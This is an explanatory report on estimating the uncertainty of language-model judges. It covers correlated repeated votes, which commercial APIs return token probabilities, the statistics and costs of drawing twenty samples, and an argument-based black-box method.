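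Each judge also voted several times on the same pair, at a temperature of 0.7. Errors were strongly correlated across a judge's votes, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By the Kish formula, five votes are therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

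Differences in output format can distort comparisons between judges. Software has to parse each judge's text to find the verdict, and Wang and colleagues warn that small models often fail to give a valid one. The July 2026 researchers therefore ran their significance tests only on items where the software could read both judges' verdicts.

Their debate experiment lacked this safeguard. When the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded A, and the researchers didn't save the original text, so they can't tell how often this happened. When a small Qwen3 model debated a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by 24 to 32 points between the first round and the last. Some of that rise may come from verdicts that were unreadable in the first round but readable later. The debate may also have mostly replaced the weaker model's verdicts with the stronger judge's, since Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1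 together reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%.

### Which services return probabilities

Mean scores, summed probabilities and SCUR need the judge's verdict probabilities, but swap tests, rubrics and majority votes don't. Teams can always read these probabilities from an open-weight model they run themselves, but a commercial service may not return them.

OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models don't return token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log probabilities (the usual format for token probabilities) nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Across the rest of the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 range, developers can request log probabilities only with the model's reasoning turned off, according to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra allow reasoning to be turned off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1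 Sol do not.

OpenAI's customers have to choose between a judge that reasons and one whose probabilities they can read. Turning reasoning off may make the judge worse, which could help explain why GPT-6 Luna was the least stable judge in Han and Kim's swap test.

Access to token probabilities can also be unreliable in models that nominally offer it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer could get the probability of the printed token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but got a server error when asking for two or more alternatives, which a mean score needs. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

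Google appears to have withdrawn access to log probabilities for the Gemini 3 series. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the two newer models didn't. A reply confirms that this is intended for all 3.x models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer says the feature worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until it stopped one day. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describe similar interruptions with Gemini 2.5.

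These threads are weaker evidence than official documentation, but they show that a judging system can lose access to probabilities without warning. Before relying on probabilities, a team should send its provider a test request to check that they are returned, whether it uses Gemini 4, Claude or another model. It should also keep a fallback, such as the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, although those were still sensitive to answer order.

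### Twenty samples instead of one probability

The simplest substitute is to run the judge many times and count its verdicts. Liu and colleagues did this for G-Eval, with 20 samples per answer. A single run is unreliable. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary in the worst case.

Suppose the true probability of a verdict is p. The standard error of its share in n samples is:

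√(p(1 − p) / n)

When a verdict's true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. Unlikely verdicts often don't appear at all. For example, a score with a probability of 3% will be missing from 20 samples more than half the time.

Twenty samples can still be enough to rank two answers. In the tides example, the mean scores were 3.8 and 4.2, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.6. With 20 samples per answer, each mean has a standard error of 0.13, and the better answer scores higher about 98% of the time, compared with 45% for a single draw. But if the true means differed by only 0.1, it would score higher only about 65% of the time. Making that gap twice its standard error would take about 290 samples per answer.

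Sampling also works poorly for pairs where the two orders give different verdicts, the very pairs that summed probabilities are supposed to settle. In the earlier example, the sum favoured Y over X by 0.95 to 0.80. With ten samples in each order, Y would get more votes about 60% of the time, X would get more about 31% of the time, and they would tie otherwise.

Cost is the other problem. The table assumes a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an output of 500, including any reasoning. The Astra price comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the other two from the changelog.

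| Judge | Price per million tokens (input, output) | One call | 20 calls | 20 calls for each of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $0.045 | $0.90 | $900 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, $10 | $0.009 | $0.18 | $180 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $0.00045 | $0.009 | $9 |

OpenAI charges less for reusing a stored prompt, which would cut the GPT-6.1 Sol bill to about $110 if the whole prompt qualifies. The discount doesn't apply to output, which matters more for a judge that reasons at length. With 5,000 output tokens per call, GPT-6 Astra would cost $5.40 per answer.

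A team that needs only a winner can use fewer samples. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The majority among 11 verdicts matched the majority among all 50 about 95% of the time, though the least stable pairs needed 15. But the judge's usual verdict may be wrong, as the repeated votes in the July 2026 study show.

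Sampling does have one advantage over reading the probabilities once at the end of a single explanation. Each run includes a new explanation, so the counts reflect how much the verdict depends on the judge's reasoning.

### Testing whether the judge changes its mind

Another way to measure a judge's uncertainty is to test whether arguments for other verdicts change its verdict. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) have the judge write an argument for each possible verdict, as if that verdict were correct. They then measure the probability of every verdict after each argument and average the results.

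Suppose a judge must decide whether an answer is true. If it gives "true" a probability of 0.95 after reading an argument for it and 0.85 after reading an argument against it, the average is 0.90, and the judge seems sure. If the second probability is 0.10 instead, the average is about 0.53, and the verdict depends on which argument the judge read. The method labels a verdict low-uncertainty if it matches the judge's original choice and is the only verdict whose average probability reaches a set threshold.

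The method helped least with the smaller, less accurate judges. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, Llama-3-70B agreed with the human labels on 78% of all items and 91% of the low-uncertainty ones. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 62% and 68%. The smaller judges also had fewer low-uncertainty verdicts. On three of the five datasets, these made up less than 5% of their verdicts, compared with more than 15% for Llama-3-70B.

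Wagner and colleagues call their method "black-box" because it doesn't use the model's internal workings, but it does use token probabilities, so it can't work as designed when those are unavailable. It takes n + n² calls for n possible verdicts, or 30 for a five-point scale. The researchers chose the threshold by comparing results with human ratings. A team could replace the probabilities with repeated samples, but taking 20 samples after each of five arguments would bring the total to 105 calls per answer.

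Asking the judge to state its confidence takes only one call. In Landesberg's test, stated confidence was closer to the true success rate than token probabilities were, but it was still unreliable.

### What to expect from current models

TrustJudge tested judges from 2024 or earlier, plus the DeepSeek model, which came out in January 2025. There appears to be no published replication on 2026 models. The July 2026 study includes newer judges, but it tested their accuracy, biases and votes, not mean scores or summed probabilities.

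TrustJudge's results suggest that a replication with newer models might find smaller gains. Summing the probabilities raised exact match much less for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o than for the two smaller Llama models. Swapping the order of the answers changes fewer verdicts for the models of late 2026 than it did for GPT-4o, so combining both orders probably has even less to correct.

The mean score may hold up better as judges get stronger. It lowered CR more for Llama-3.1-70B than for either smaller Llama, and even a strong judge will give many answers the same score if it prints whole numbers. A replication could use a recent open-weight model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, because anyone can read its probabilities. It should score every method on the same pairs, allow enough tokens for the judge to finish reasoning, and include a coin flip for ties.
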